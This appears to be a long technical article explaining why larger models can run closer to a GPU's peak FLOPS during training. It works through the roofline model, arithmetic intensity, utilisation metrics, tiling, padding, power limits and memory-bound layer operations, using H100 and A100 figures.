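# Why training large models gets easier to run near peak FLOPS: how compute and memory traffic scale with model size and sequence length

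## Peak FLOPS, memory traffic and the claim that scale raises utilisation

Training a large language model means adjusting billions of stored numbers, called weights, until the model predicts text well. Training runs on specialised processors, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs) from NVIDIA and tensor processing units (TPUs) from Google. Chip makers state each chip's peak rate in FLOPS, floating-point operations per second, where one operation (a FLOP) is a single addition or multiplication. Training runs often reach only about half of that rate. A chip costs much the same whether its arithmetic units are busy or idle, so a run's cost depends heavily on its utilisation, the share of the peak rate it achieves.

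A common argument is that larger models make high utilisation easier to reach. The arithmetic in a matrix multiplication grows with the cube of the matrix dimension, while the data moved grows only with the square, so multiplying larger matrices takes more arithmetic per byte moved. Judging this argument requires knowing what a chip does during training and what can slow it down.

### The arithmetic of a training step

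Nearly all large language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of similar layers as tokens (words or pieces of words). Between layers, each token is represented by a vector of D numbers, where D is the model's width. Most of the work inside a layer is multiplying these vectors by weight matrices. If a chip handles B tokens at once, their vectors form a matrix of B rows and D columns. Multiplying it by a weight matrix of D rows and F columns takes about 2BDF FLOPs, since each combination of row, column and shared index needs one multiplication and one addition.

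The forward pass takes 2BDF FLOPs for this matrix. The backward pass, which finds how each weight should change, requires two more multiplications of the same size, one for the gradient of the weights and one for the gradient of the layer's input. The total is 6BDF. Since the matrix has DF weights, this gives the usual rule of six FLOPs per weight per token. *How To Scale Your Model* (Austin, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), an online textbook from Google DeepMind, derives the rule in the same way.

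Transformers also perform operations other than matrix multiplication, such as normalising vectors and applying a simple function to each entry. Horace He (2022), in *Making Deep Learning Go Brrrr From First Principles*, cites a count for BERT, an early language model, in which these operations made up 0.2% of the FLOPs. But they took far more than 0.2% of the time, because moving data slowed the chip to a rate 250 to 700 times lower than it reached on matrix multiplications.

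### Where the data sit

He compares a GPU to a factory with a warehouse some distance away. The factory floor is the on-chip memory, the caches and registers beside the arithmetic units, which is very fast but holds only some tens of megabytes on a current chip. The warehouse is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits next to the processor and holds the weights and most intermediate results. The H100, the NVIDIA GPU used as the worked example below, has 80 gigabytes of HBM. Anything that does not fit there has to be stored on other chips and reached over a slower link.

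An operation normally reads its inputs from HBM and writes its result back. If it does only one or two FLOPs on each number, it spends nearly all of its time moving data while the arithmetic units sit idle.

They also stand idle when they have no instructions. He uses "overhead" to mean the time that Python and the training software spend working out what to run next. In the time Python needs for one addition, an A100 (the GPU generation before the H100) could carry out 9.75 million FLOPs. Overhead per operation stays roughly constant as matrices grow, so it causes less idle time when operations are large. Larger matrices therefore raise utilisation for a reason separate from compute growing as the cube of matrix size and memory traffic as the square, and a measurement of utilisation alone does not distinguish the two effects.

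### The roofline model

The roofline model is the standard tool for the data-movement problem. Samuel Williams, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to estimate how scientific programs would run on IBM's forthcoming Cell processor. He had neither the chip nor a simulator, so he calculated upper bounds on the programs' performance. Berkeley Lab's *Roofline Model Boosts Manycore Code Optimization Efforts* dates the first results to 2006 and credits the name to David Patterson, Williams's thesis adviser. *Roofline* (Williams, Waterman and Patterson, 2009) presented the model in its general form.

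It needs one property of the program, its arithmetic intensity: the FLOPs it performs per byte it moves over a given link. Williams and colleagues preferred the term "operational intensity", because they wanted to count only the bytes that reach main memory after the caches have done their work; writers on language models mostly use the older term for the same quantity. The rule is then

$$\text{attainable FLOPS} = \min(\text{peak FLOPS},\ \text{bandwidth} \times \text{arithmetic intensity}).$$

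Attainable FLOPS rises with arithmetic intensity until it reaches the hardware's peak, then stays flat. It levels off at the ridge point, an intensity equal to peak FLOPS divided by memory bandwidth. Operations below the ridge point are memory-bound and run faster as their intensity increases, while those above it are compute-bound and don't speed up with higher intensity.

For the H100, NVIDIA lists 1,979 teraFLOPS (trillion FLOPS) in bf16, a two-byte number format common in training. That figure assumes a trick that skips zeros in suitably sparse matrices. Ordinary dense matrices get half, about 989. Memory bandwidth is 3.35 terabytes per second, so the ridge point is

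$$\frac{989 \times 10^{12}}{3.35 \times 10^{12}} \approx 295 \text{ FLOPs per byte}.$$

An operation that does 100 FLOPs per byte can reach at most 335 teraFLOPS on this chip, about a third of peak. At 300 FLOPs per byte it can in principle reach the full 989 teraFLOPS, and increasing the ratio to 3,000 doesn't raise that limit.

A dot product, which multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, runs far below peak FLOPS. Austin and colleagues count 4N bytes to read two bf16 vectors of length N, 2 bytes to write the answer, and N multiplications and N − 1 additions. The intensity is therefore (2N − 1)/(4N + 2), which approaches one half as N grows. At half a FLOP per byte, the H100's memory can support about 1.7 teraFLOPS, under 0.2% of peak. That peak is for the chip's matrix units, whereas a dot product runs on its general-purpose units. NVIDIA lists 67 teraFLOPS for 32-bit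 arithmetic on those units, which gives a ridge point of 20 FLOPs per byte, still far above the dot product's intensity. Lengthening the vectors from a thousand entries to a billion barely changes the intensity, because size raises intensity only for operations that use each number many times.

He ran a small experiment that traces the whole roofline. On an A100, he repeatedly doubled every entry of a long vector before writing the vector back to memory. Each 32-bit entry needs four bytes read and four written however many times it is doubled, so the number of doublings sets the intensity. With one doubling, the chip ran at 0.2 teraFLOPS. As he added doublings, the rate rose in proportion and the running time hardly changed, until the rate levelled off somewhere between 32 and 64 doublings, near the 9.75 teraFLOPS that the chip can reach on such work. The rule predicts that the rate will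 level off at about 52 doublings.

Austin and colleagues apply the same rule to links between chips as to HBM, but for those links the corner lies at many more FLOPs per byte. The bandwidths in the table come from SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H100 SXM*, with the network's two 200-gigabit connections converted to bytes. NVIDIA lists NVLink, the connection inside a server, at 900 gigabytes per second because it adds the two directions together.

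| Link from one H100 | Bandwidth | Ridge point (bf16) |
|---|---|---|
| Its own HBM | 3,350 GB/s | about 295 FLOPs per byte |
| Chips in the same server (NVLink) | 450 GB/s | about 2,200 |
| Other servers (network) | 50 GB/s | about 19,800 |

So a multiplication can be comfortably compute-bound with respect to memory and still leave the chip waiting on the network.

The ridge point also moves from one chip generation to the next. Williams and colleagues found ridge points between 0.33 and 6.7 FLOPs per byte on the four systems they tested, and they already regarded 6.7 as hard to program for. Those machines worked with eight-byte numbers, so it is fairer to compare FLOPs per number, which gives about 55 for the highest of the four and 590 for the H100. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, report that NVIDIA's 64-bit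 FLOPS grew 80-fold from 2012 to 2022 while bandwidth grew 17-fold, which raised the ridge point nearly five times. For Blackwell, the generation after the H100, SemiAnalysis puts the intensity needed for full use at about the same level as the H100's in most number formats. A model that stayed the same size from 2012 to 2022 would have become harder to run near peak with each new chip, so part of any gain from scale has only offset the rise in the ridge point.

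The roofline is a somewhat loose upper bound because it assumes that data movement and arithmetic overlap perfectly. With no overlap, the two times add, so an operation at the ridge point would take twice as long as the roofline predicts. Austin and colleagues also observe that H100s usually reach at most 80–85% of their stated peak, even when nothing else limits them.

### Measuring utilisation

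For a whole training run the usual yardstick is model FLOPs utilisation (MFU), which *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) defines as

$$\text{MFU} = \frac{\text{tokens per second} \times \text{FLOPs required per token}}{\text{peak FLOPS}}.$$

By the rule of six, a model with 70 billion weights requires 4.2 × 10¹¹ FLOPs per token, ignoring some arithmetic in attention (the step in which tokens exchange information). An H100 that processes 1,000 tokens per second therefore has an MFU of about 42%.

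The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, called activations, which take up a lot of memory. Austin and colleagues put the total at 84 terabytes for a model of width 8,192 with 64 layers and four million tokens per step. Many runs therefore discard activations and recompute them when the backward pass needs them. Hardware FLOPs utilisation (HFU) counts this repeated work, while MFU counts only the FLOPs the model requires, a distinction that *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022) explains in detail. Recomputing everything adds a second forward pass, so the chip performs eight FLOPs per weight per token instead of the required six, and a run with an MFU of 42% has an HFU of 56%. The paper's method recomputes only the parts of attention that take little compute, which adds just 2.7% to the FLOPs for a model the size of GPT-3. Comparing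 two runs therefore requires knowing which measure each team reported.

The "GPU utilisation" on a standard monitoring screen is different from both measures. It is roughly the share of time when the chip is running anything at all, so it can stay high while a memory-bound operation leaves the arithmetic units almost idle.

### Dividing a model across chips

Large models do not fit on one chip. The weights of a 175-billion-parameter model take up 350 gigabytes in bf16, more than four times the H100's memory, and training also has to store gradients and activations. Training teams divide the work across chips in several ways, usually in combination. The first three definitions here follow *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (Hagemann, Weinbach and colleagues, 2023).

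- Data parallelism gives each chip, or group of chips, its own copy of the model and a different share of the examples, and the copies combine their gradients before each update.
- Tensor parallelism cuts the weight matrices into slices, so that several chips work on one multiplication and exchange partial results inside every layer.
- Pipeline parallelism puts successive layers on different chips, which hand activations forward and gradients back.
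- Expert parallelism applies to mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel blocks called experts, and it places the experts on different chips and sends each token to the chips that hold its own.

Every one of these adds traffic on the slower links in the table.

### The claim, and three things it can mean

Austin and colleagues argue that, on a single chip, larger matrix multiplications make "it ... easier to hit the compute-saturated limit", because multiplying two N×N matrices takes compute that scales as N³ but data transfer that scales only as N². They say this scaling is extremely unusual among operations and is much of the reason architectures built from matrix multiplication dominate.

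Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues (2023) make a similar argument about network traffic in *SWARM Parallelism*. They wanted to train large models on cheap, scattered machines with slow connections, and modelled a pipeline in which each stage multiplies its input by an n × n matrix and sends the result on. Computation time grows as n³ and communication time as n² at most, which they called the "square-cube law" of distributed training, after Galileo's principle about volume and surface area. They concluded that pipelines need less network capacity per unit of computing time as models get wider, and then tested this. They did not extend the conclusion to every method. When data parallelism spreads one copy of the weights over many chips, traffic grows with the number of weights, and the advantage shrinks.

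Both versions concern matrices whose sides all grow together. In the pipeline model, the input data is an n × n matrix, so a model twice as wide also receives twice as many rows of data. In practice, a training team chooses the width and the number of tokens per chip separately, so the effect of width on utilisation depends heavily on how the team changes the tokens per chip.

The claim is also about training, and it doesn't extend to generating text one token at a time, where each weight is read from memory and used on a single token. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026) puts this at about two FLOPs per byte. Wider matrices don't change that ratio.

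Even within training, people run together three statements that need separate evidence. The first is that arithmetic intensity rises with model size. A hand calculation can settle this once the operation, the link and the quantities held fixed are specified.

Another claim is that utilisation rises with scale. Higher arithmetic intensity raises utilisation only if the operation starts below the ridge point. On an H100, going from 100 to 200 FLOPs per byte of HBM traffic doubles the attainable rate, but going from 600 to 1,200 leaves it unchanged. MFU covers the whole run, including overhead, idle time in the pipeline and traffic between chips, so it can stay flat or fall even as the intensity of every large matrix multiplication rises.

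Sources disagree on the broadest claim, that training gets easier at scale. In a passage headed "Why MFU Decreases with Scale", *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that larger models need more parallelism and therefore more communication. In the tests in *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, utilisation rose with model size up to a trillion weights. But those tests used no data parallelism, so they ran on far fewer chips than a full training run of such a model would need. A bigger model has bigger matrices and usually more chips to divide them among, and the cube-and-square argument covers only the matrices.

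## One matrix multiplication on one chip

The cube-and-square argument is easiest to check on a single multiplication on one chip, where the only link is between HBM and the processor. As in a transformer layer, the chip multiplies B token vectors of length D by a D × F weight matrix. All values are in bf16, which uses two bytes per number.

### The intensity formula

The multiplication takes 2BDF FLOPs. If every matrix crosses the HBM link exactly once, the chip reads 2BD bytes of token vectors and 2DF bytes of weights, and writes 2BF bytes of results. Its arithmetic intensity is therefore

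$$\frac{2BDF}{2(BD + DF + BF)} = \frac{1}{1/B + 1/D + 1/F}.$$

When all three sides equal N, this comes to N/3, so doubling N doubles the intensity, which is the common argument in its simplest form. An H100 has a ridge point of 295 FLOPs per byte, so a square multiplication becomes compute-bound at about N = 885. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, get almost the same side, 896, for one-byte numbers. The H100 does arithmetic on one-byte numbers twice as fast as on two-byte numbers, but it also has half as many bytes to move, so the two changes cancel.

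The formula also applies to the backward pass. Each of its two multiplications involves matrices of the same three shapes, with a different one as the output, so it requires the same FLOPs and moves the same number of bytes as the forward multiplication.

When the sides differ, the smallest one largely determines the intensity, which always lies between a third of that side and its full length. NVIDIA's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide* has an example with sides of 8,192, 128 and 8,192, which gives 124 FLOPs per byte, while three sides of 8,192 give 2,730. The ridge point of the V100, two GPU generations before the H100, is about 139, so the thin multiplication is memory-bound and the square one is compute-bound. A multiplication with three sides of 2,048 involves exactly as much arithmetic as the thin one but would reach 683 FLOPs per byte. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph show that,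 for any fixed amount of arithmetic, traffic is lowest when the three sides are equal.

### Widening the model while the tokens stay fixed

In the table, B stays at 4,096 tokens per chip and only the weight matrix widens, because training teams set the width and the tokens per chip separately. The figures are for an H100 with perfect data reuse. The two middle columns show how long the arithmetic would take at peak FLOPS and how long HBM would take to move the data.

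| D = F | FLOPs per byte | Arithmetic | HBM traffic | Highest possible share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 241 | 2.2 µs | 2.7 µs | 82% |
| 1,024 | 455 | 8.7 µs | 5.6 µs | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,365 | 139 µs | 30 µs | 100% |
| 12,288 | 2,458 | 1,251 µs | 150 µs | 100% |

Intensity rises at every step, as the argument predicts, but the limit on utilisation rises only at the first. Between widths of 1,024 and 12,288, intensity grows more than fivefold without raising the limit, because arithmetic already takes longer than memory traffic at 1,024. A transformer with a width of 1,024 and 24 layers has only about 300 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. This mechanism therefore can't explain why very large models might run closer to peak than large ones.

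Widening the model can never raise the intensity above B, the number of tokens. When D and F are much larger than B, the intensity is roughly B, which gives the rule of thumb in *How To Scale Your Model* that the number of tokens per chip must exceed the ridge point, about 300 on an H100. With 128 tokens, the intensity can't exceed 128 FLOPs per byte, so the multiplication can't be compute-bound on an H100 however wide the weight matrix is. With 4,096 tokens, the limit is well above the ridge point. The tokens can come from one sequence or many. If 128 GPUs share 512 sequences of 4,096 tokens, each GPU gets about 16,000 tokens, far more than it needs.

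Real runs can have a much smaller margin, because the critical batch size limits the number of tokens per step and pipeline parallelism splits each chip's share into smaller pieces. For Falcon-180B, which has 180 billion weights, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that each GPU multiplied a 12,288 × 6,144 slice of weights by about 2,048 tokens at a time. The formula gives a comfortable 1,365 FLOPs per byte for that shape, but a wider model would have raised this ratio only a little because the number of tokens is the smallest dimension.

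Width does help in a way that the rule of thumb hides. Setting the exact formula equal to 295 gives the number of tokens a chip needs for a given width:

| D = F | Tokens needed on an H100 |
|---|---|
| 512 | no number is enough |
| 1,024 | 696 |
| 4,096 | 345 |
| 12,288 | 310 |

At a width of 512, the intensity can't exceed 256 however many tokens the chip processes, so a model that narrow can't reach the ridge point. Wider models can reach it with fewer tokens per chip, but most of that reduction comes from the first increases in width. Tripling the width from 4,096 to 12,288 lowers the requirement by 35 tokens, and no width lowers it below 295.

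### When the matrices outgrow the chip

These figures all assume that each matrix crosses the HBM link once. When the matrices are 8,192 by 8,192, each takes 134 megabytes, but the H100's largest on-chip memory, its L2 cache, holds only 50 megabytes. The processor therefore has to fetch some numbers more than once, so the traffic exceeds the combined size of the three matrices.

Some of this repeated traffic is unavoidable. In *I/O Complexity*, Hong and Kung (1981) modeled a machine with a slow memory and a fast memory that holds only S values. The machine can compute a result only when all of its inputs are in fast memory, and copying a value from one memory to the other counts as a transfer. They proved that the ordinary method of multiplying two N×N matrices needs at least on the order of N³/√S transfers, whatever the sequence of steps.

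The proof divides the calculation into stretches of S transfers each. During one stretch the processor can use at most 2S numbers, the S it starts with and the S it brings in. With these it can do at most on the order of S^(3/2) multiply-adds (one multiplication plus one addition). This is the same relation between volume and surface as in the original argument, applied here to the piece of the problem that fits on the chip. The whole multiplication needs N³ multiply-adds, so it takes at least about N³/S^(3/2) stretches of S transfers each, or at least about N³/√S transfers in total.

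On a given chip, traffic eventually grows with the cube of the matrix size, as arithmetic does, so intensity levels off at the order of √S. The usual statement that traffic grows with the square of the matrix size is therefore wrong in the limit.

How high that ceiling is depends on the constant, which Smith, Lowery and colleagues (2017), in *A Tight I/O Lower Bound for Matrix Multiplication*, pinned down. For large matrices the least possible traffic is 2N³/√S numbers, or one number moved for every √S/2 multiply-adds. They also gave a method that comes close to it:

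1. Keep a square block of the output in fast memory, about √S entries on each side.
2. Bring in a matching piece of one column of the first matrix and of one row of the second, about √S numbers each.
3. Use them to update every entry of the block, then discard them and bring in the next pair.

Each round moves 2√S numbers and performs S multiply-adds. Kwasniewski, Kabić and colleagues (2019) later derived a schedule within 0.03% of the optimum for 10 megabytes of fast memory.

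A 50-megabyte cache holds 25 million bf16 numbers. The ceiling is half the square root of that, or 2,500 multiply-adds per number moved. A multiply-add is two FLOPs and a bf16 number is two bytes, so this is also 2,500 FLOPs per byte. In practice, chips usually store each partial sum in four bytes, which halves the number of output entries that fit and lowers the ceiling to about 1,770 FLOPs per byte.

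Either figure is at least six times the H100's ridge point of 295 FLOPs per byte, so the error does little harm. Square matrices pass the ridge point at a side of about 885, and the simple formula doesn't reach 2,500 until a side of 7,500. When the cube-and-square relation breaks down, the multiplication is already limited by compute, and more FLOPs per byte would not make it faster. In principle, 0.7 megabytes of on-chip memory would be enough to keep a large multiplication above the ridge point. Future chips won't necessarily have the same margin, because the ceiling grows only with the square root of on-chip memory. A chip with twice the ridge point would need four times the on-chip memory to keep it.

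### Tiles and the shared cache

A GPU can't work on a 5,000 by 5,000 block all at once because its arithmetic units are divided among separate multiprocessors, 108 of them on an A100, each with its own small memory. Matrix libraries such as NVIDIA's cuBLAS therefore divide the output matrix into tiles. Each multiprocessor computes one tile at a time by stepping along the dimension that the two input matrices share.

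A common tile is 128 by 256. At each step, the multiprocessor loads 128 numbers from one matrix and 256 from the other, a total of 768 bytes, and performs 128 × 256 multiply-adds, or 65,536 FLOPs. That is about 85 FLOPs per byte, regardless of the size of the full matrices. If every tile fetched its inputs from HBM, an H100 could reach at most 29% of its peak FLOPS, however wide the model.

The L2 cache, which all the multiprocessors share, prevents this. Tiles in the same row of the output use the same rows of the first input matrix, and tiles in the same column use the same columns of the second. If multiprocessors work on neighbouring tiles at the same time, HBM has to supply each piece only once, and the cache can serve the remaining requests. In one of NVIDIA's examples, an A100 computes a 2,304 by 1,536 output as 9 × 12 tiles, one on each of its 108 multiprocessors. For HBM traffic,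 the 108 tiles are equivalent to a single tile the size of the whole output, so the same calculation gives 922 FLOPs per byte instead of 85.

The claim holds at the HBM level only because of this sharing, which depends on software. NVIDIA advises programmers that memory speed is best when they reuse data from L2, and matrix libraries order their tiles to increase that reuse.

At 85 FLOPs per byte, an H100 running at its full 989 teraFLOPS would move 11.6 terabytes per second from L2 to its multiprocessors, about three and a half times what HBM can deliver. Recent GPUs reduce this load by letting several multiprocessors share one read. A wider model does not reduce it, because the tiles stop growing once the matrices are large enough for the biggest tiles.

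### Measured times on an A100

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph timed cuBLAS on an A100 across a range of matrix sizes and found three regimes. The smallest multiplications all took about 4.5 microseconds. In a middle range, the time grew in proportion to the side length of the matrix. For large matrices, it grew with the cube of the side length, as expected when arithmetic is the limit. They attribute the 4.5-microsecond floor to latency, meaning fixed costs such as starting the operation. They think the middle range probably reflects occupancy, because a small output has too few tiles to keep every multiprocessor busy, and a somewhat larger one can use some of the idle multiprocessors.

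Utilisation climbs steeply through the first two regimes. Doubling the side of the matrices requires eight times the arithmetic, but the multiplication takes no longer at the floor and only twice as long in the middle range. The cube-and-square argument doesn't explain either effect, because the time for a memory-bound multiplication would grow with its traffic, and so with the square of the side, and the curve has no quadratic section.

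The chip's specifications suggest why. The earlier version of the A100 has a peak of 312 teraFLOPS and a memory bandwidth of about 1.55 terabytes per second, so multiplying two square matrices is memory-bound only when they are smaller than about 600 × 600. Moving the data at that size takes 1.4 microseconds, less than a third of the floor. For square matrices, then, fixed overhead almost completely masks the HBM limit.

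Anthony, Hatef and colleagues (2024), in *The Case for Co-Designing Model Architectures with Hardware*, measured the same rise in throughput with matrix size on V100s and A100s, but attributed it to small multiplications being memory-bound. That is right for thin matrices, where a chip has few tokens and many weights to read. For square matrices, the timing curve points to latency and idle multiprocessors. The two causes have different remedies. Engineers can reduce fixed overhead by combining small operations into larger ones, without widening the model, but multiplications that are memory-bound because they have too few tokens need more of them.

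None of this affects the largest models much. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that a typical multiplication on one GPU takes 1 to 10 milliseconds in current training, so a floor of 4.5 microseconds is less than half a percent of that time.

The shared dimension also affects throughput, but less. NVIDIA found that throughput on an A100 improves as this dimension grows, even when the output is already large. Each tile takes some work to set up and write out, and a longer dot product spreads that work over more arithmetic.

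### Dimensions that fit the hardware badly

Throughput doesn't rise smoothly with matrix size, because a library computes every tile in full, even one that the matrix only partly covers. NVIDIA demonstrated this on an A100 with tiles 128 columns wide. An output with 128 columns fills one column of tiles exactly. At 136 columns, the chip computes a second column of tiles in which only 6% of the work is useful, and the running time stays the same up to 256 columns. NVIDIA forced cuBLAS to keep the same tile size for this test. Normally cuBLAS would switch to a narrower tile and waste less work, though smaller tiles also reuse less data.

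The number of multiprocessors causes a similar loss. The 2,304 by 1,536 output has 108 tiles, one for each multiprocessor. Widening it to 1,544 columns adds nine tiles, which run after the first 108 finish and leave 99 multiprocessors idle. The running time roughly doubles for half a percent more work. The loss is smaller on larger matrices. After four full rounds, an almost empty fifth lowers throughput by about a fifth instead of a half. Widths that are powers of two never fill the A100 evenly with the usual tiles, because 108 is divisible by 27 and a power of two is not.

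Dimensions also need to match how the matrix units read memory. On an A100, Anthony and colleagues recommend multiples of 64 for two-byte numbers. A widely copied design from the GPT-3 family, with 2.7 billion weights, divides a width of 2,560 among 32 attention heads (parallel units within the attention step), so each head gets 80 numbers, which is not a multiple of 64. With 20 heads, each gets 128. Anthony and colleagues found that changes of this kind made the model run 1.18 times as fast with about the same number of weights. Across the models they compared, better shapes raised throughput by up to 39%. They report that accuracy held up but caution that cutting the number of heads can reduce it.

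A larger matrix multiplication can sometimes finish sooner than a smaller one. Anthony and colleagues cite Andrej Karpathy, who got a 25% speed-up in nanoGPT, a small open-source training program, by enlarging its vocabulary from 50,257 entries to 50,304, the next multiple of 64. A common recipe sets the inner width of a feed-forward layer at 8/3 of the model width, which would be about 10,923 for Llama-2-7B. Meta instead chose 11,008, a multiple of 256. Anthony and colleagues searched the neighbouring sizes by brute force and found that 11,008 was among the fastest.

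Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, measured how much extra computation padding adds on newer chips. They multiplied square matrices on H100s and on GB200s, a Blackwell system, and used hardware counters to compare the FLOPs executed with the FLOPs required. For matrices with sides below 512, the excess could be more than 50%. From 4,096 upwards, it averaged 2–3% for sides that were multiples of 128 and around 5% for arbitrary sides, with a worst case of about 12%. Padding is therefore another reason why small matrices run less efficiently, and its effect too mostly disappears at the widths of today's large models.

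The shape of the matrices can affect throughput even when padding isn't a factor. *Evaluating CUDA Tile for AI Workloads on Hopper and Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that cuBLAS reached 533 teraFLOPS multiplying 4,096 × 4,096 bf16 matrices on an H100 NVL, a version of the H100 with a low power limit. It reached 561 teraFLOPS on a rectangular multiplication from the feed-forward layer of LLaMA-7B, which the paper attributes to better use of the L2 cache. Someone comparing two models of different widths could easily mistake a difference like this for an effect of scale.

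### Power as a limit past the ridge point

Electrical power explains much of the gap between the H100 NVL's stated peak and the speed it reaches on a square multiplication with sides of 4,096. Memory bandwidth doesn't explain the gap, because the multiplication has an intensity of 1,365 FLOPs per byte. Chip makers state peak FLOPS at the highest clock speed, but a large multiplication draws so much power that the GPU has to slow its clock. If the matrix units are busy for 95% of cycles and the clock runs at 85% of its maximum, the chip delivers about 81% of its peak.

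*Joule is FLOP* (Liu, Mo and colleagues, 2026) studies the power limit on recent NVIDIA chips, including the H100 NVL, capped at about 400 watts, and the Blackwell B200, capped at about 1,000 watts. On large multiplications, good software keeps the matrix units busy about 95% of the time. Once the chip reaches its power cap, the running time is roughly the energy the multiplication needs divided by the cap. Moving data uses energy even when it adds no time, so moving less data lets the clock run faster.

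Raising intensity beyond the ridge point can still help, because it reduces the energy used to move data. Liu and colleagues measured where the energy went when a B200 multiplied matrices with sides of 8,192 in a one-byte number format. With PyTorch's default method, moving data took 17.9% of the energy, although it overlapped with the arithmetic and added no delay. They then wrote a version that uses all the memory reserved for partial sums for one wide tile, where existing software usually splits it between two. As in Smith and colleagues' method, keeping a larger block of output on the chip reduces traffic. Compared with the best version in cuBLAS, theirs took 0.6% more clock cycles but used 5.6% less energy and finished 5.19% faster. Over 60 matrix shapes from the Qwen3 models, the average gain was 4.94% on the B200 and 6.64% on the H100 NVL.

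Widening a model alone achieves little of this gain. In the B200 test, HBM reads used only 3.8% of the energy. The remaining 14.1 points of the 17.9% went to moving data between the two halves of the chip and from L2 to the multiprocessors, where traffic depends mainly on the size and placement of the tiles. Even a model wide enough to make HBM reads negligible would therefore run at most about 4% faster, and somewhat less in practice, because a faster clock needs a higher voltage, which increases the energy used by every operation.

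## A transformer layer as it gets wider

With 4,096 tokens per chip, the weight multiplications are already compute-bound on an H100 at a width of 1,024. If wider models still run closer to peak, the gain has to come from the rest of the layer.

Besides multiplying matrices, a transformer layer normalises its vectors (rescales each one to a standard size) and applies an activation function, a simple formula, to every entry of the feed-forward layer's inner vectors. It also adds each block's input to its output, a step called a residual addition. Some models also use dropout, which sets random entries to zero during training.

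These operations do little arithmetic on each number. A residual addition in bf16 reads two numbers and writes one, so it does one FLOP for six bytes. *Data Movement Is All You Need* (Ivanov, Dryden and colleagues, 2020) counts about seven FLOPs per number for the normalisation in BERT, or fewer than two per byte. Both are below the ridge point of the H100's general-purpose units, which is 20 FLOPs per byte. Longer vectors add FLOPs and bytes in the same proportion, so these operations are memory-bound at any width.

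### The BERT profile

Ivanov and colleagues timed every operation in one layer of BERT-large, which has a width of 1,024. They ran the forward and backward passes in PyTorch on a V100, with 16-bit numbers and eight sequences of 512 tokens. Matrix multiplications made up 99.8% of the FLOPs but took 61% of the running time.

Softmax, which turns attention scores into weights, took about 15% of the time, and how long it takes depends on the sequence length. The remaining 24% went to normalisation, biases (learned numbers that the layer adds to its vectors), activation functions, dropout and residual additions. This share should shrink as a layer gets wider.

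### Why the share falls with width

If the inner width F is 4D, as in BERT, the layer has 12D² weights, with 4D² in attention and 8D² in the feed-forward part. The forward pass therefore needs 24D² FLOPs per token.

The memory-bound operations work on vectors, so their traffic per token grows only with D. Without dropout, and counting each read or write of D numbers as one movement, a plausible layer has 30 of them:

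- two normalisations, each with one read and one write (4)
- two residual additions, each with two reads and one write (6)
- an activation function on a vector of length 4D (8)
- biases after the attention block and after both feed-forward matrices (12)

In bf16 this comes to 60D bytes. On an H100, the time for these movements divided by the time for the weight multiplications is

$$\frac{60D \,/\, (3.35 \times 10^{12})}{24D^2 \,/\, (989 \times 10^{12})} \approx \frac{740}{D}.$$

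The memory-bound operations therefore take about 72% as long as the multiplications at a width of 1,024, 18% at 4,096 and 6% at 12,288. The number of tokens cancels out because both times are proportional to it. Giving the chip more tokens can make a thin weight multiplication compute-bound, but it doesn't change this ratio.

The BERT profile can be used to check this calculation. BERT's layer has 54 movements per token in the forward pass because it also uses dropout and has biases on three more attention matrices. With the V100's lower ridge point of 139, the calculation predicts a ratio of 61%, and the measured times give 57%. Both kinds of work ran at roughly 60–65% of their theoretical speed, so the shortfalls nearly cancel in the ratio.

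The backward pass makes about as many data movements as the forward pass but does twice the arithmetic, so its ratio should be about half as large. In the profile it was 42%, because some backward operations used memory bandwidth inefficiently. For example, computing the gradient for the normalisation weights took 184 microseconds, while the forward normalisation moved as much data in 63 microseconds.

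Measurements at other widths mostly fit this pattern. In *Demystifying BERT* (2021), Pati, Aga and colleagues varied BERT's layer size on an AMD MI100 and found that matrix multiplications took a larger share of the time in wider layers. Anthony and colleagues report that matrix multiplications took 68.3% of the time in a layer of a medium-sized model and 94.9% in a layer of a large one.

*Chopper* (Kurzynski, Aga and Wu, 2025) reports a less favourable profile of Llama 3 8B, which has a width of 4,096, training on eight AMD MI300X GPUs. Matrix multiplications took about 60% of the forward and backward time, hardly more than in BERT, which is a quarter as wide. But the other 40% includes all of attention, even its matrix multiplications, because attention ran as a single program. By the same count as above, a Llama 3 layer also has about 30 movements per token, and on these chips they should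 take about 14% as long as the weight multiplications. Most of the 40% was therefore probably attention, along with vector operations running below full memory speed. *Chopper* found that one normalisation took longer than another with identical arithmetic because it overlapped with communication between the chips.

The 740 in the formula is specific to the H100 and bf16. It rises in proportion to the ridge point, so a chip with twice the ridge point needs a layer twice as wide to keep the same ratio. Faster number formats have a similar effect. When Pati and colleagues switched BERT from 32-bit to mixed 16- and 32-bit training, the matrix multiplications sped up more than everything else, and their share of the time fell from 60% to 45%. If an H100 multiplies one-byte numbers but keeps its vectors in bf16, the ratio doubles to about 1,480/D.

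### Fusing operations

Much of this traffic is avoidable. If a program applies a cosine to a vector twice in separate operations, the chip reads the vector, writes the result, reads it back and writes the new result. A program that performs both steps before writing anything needs only one read and one write. *Making Deep Learning Go Brrrr From First Principles* uses this example to explain operator fusion, which it calls the most important optimisation in deep learning compilers. It also explains that a complicated activation function takes almost as long as a simple one because the chip spends the time moving the vector.

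In the 30-movement layer, fusing the inner bias with the activation function saves 8 movements. Fusing each output bias with the residual addition and normalisation that follow it saves 3 more per block. That leaves 16, and the ratio falls to about 390/D. The table shows the result on an H100, assuming the weight multiplications run at peak and nothing else takes time.

| Width D | Memory-bound time as a share of multiplication time, unfused | The same, fused | Highest possible share of peak, unfused | The same, fused |
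|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 72% | 38% | 58% | 72% |
| 4,096 | 18% | 10% | 85% | 91% |
| 12,288 | 6% | 3% | 94% | 97% |

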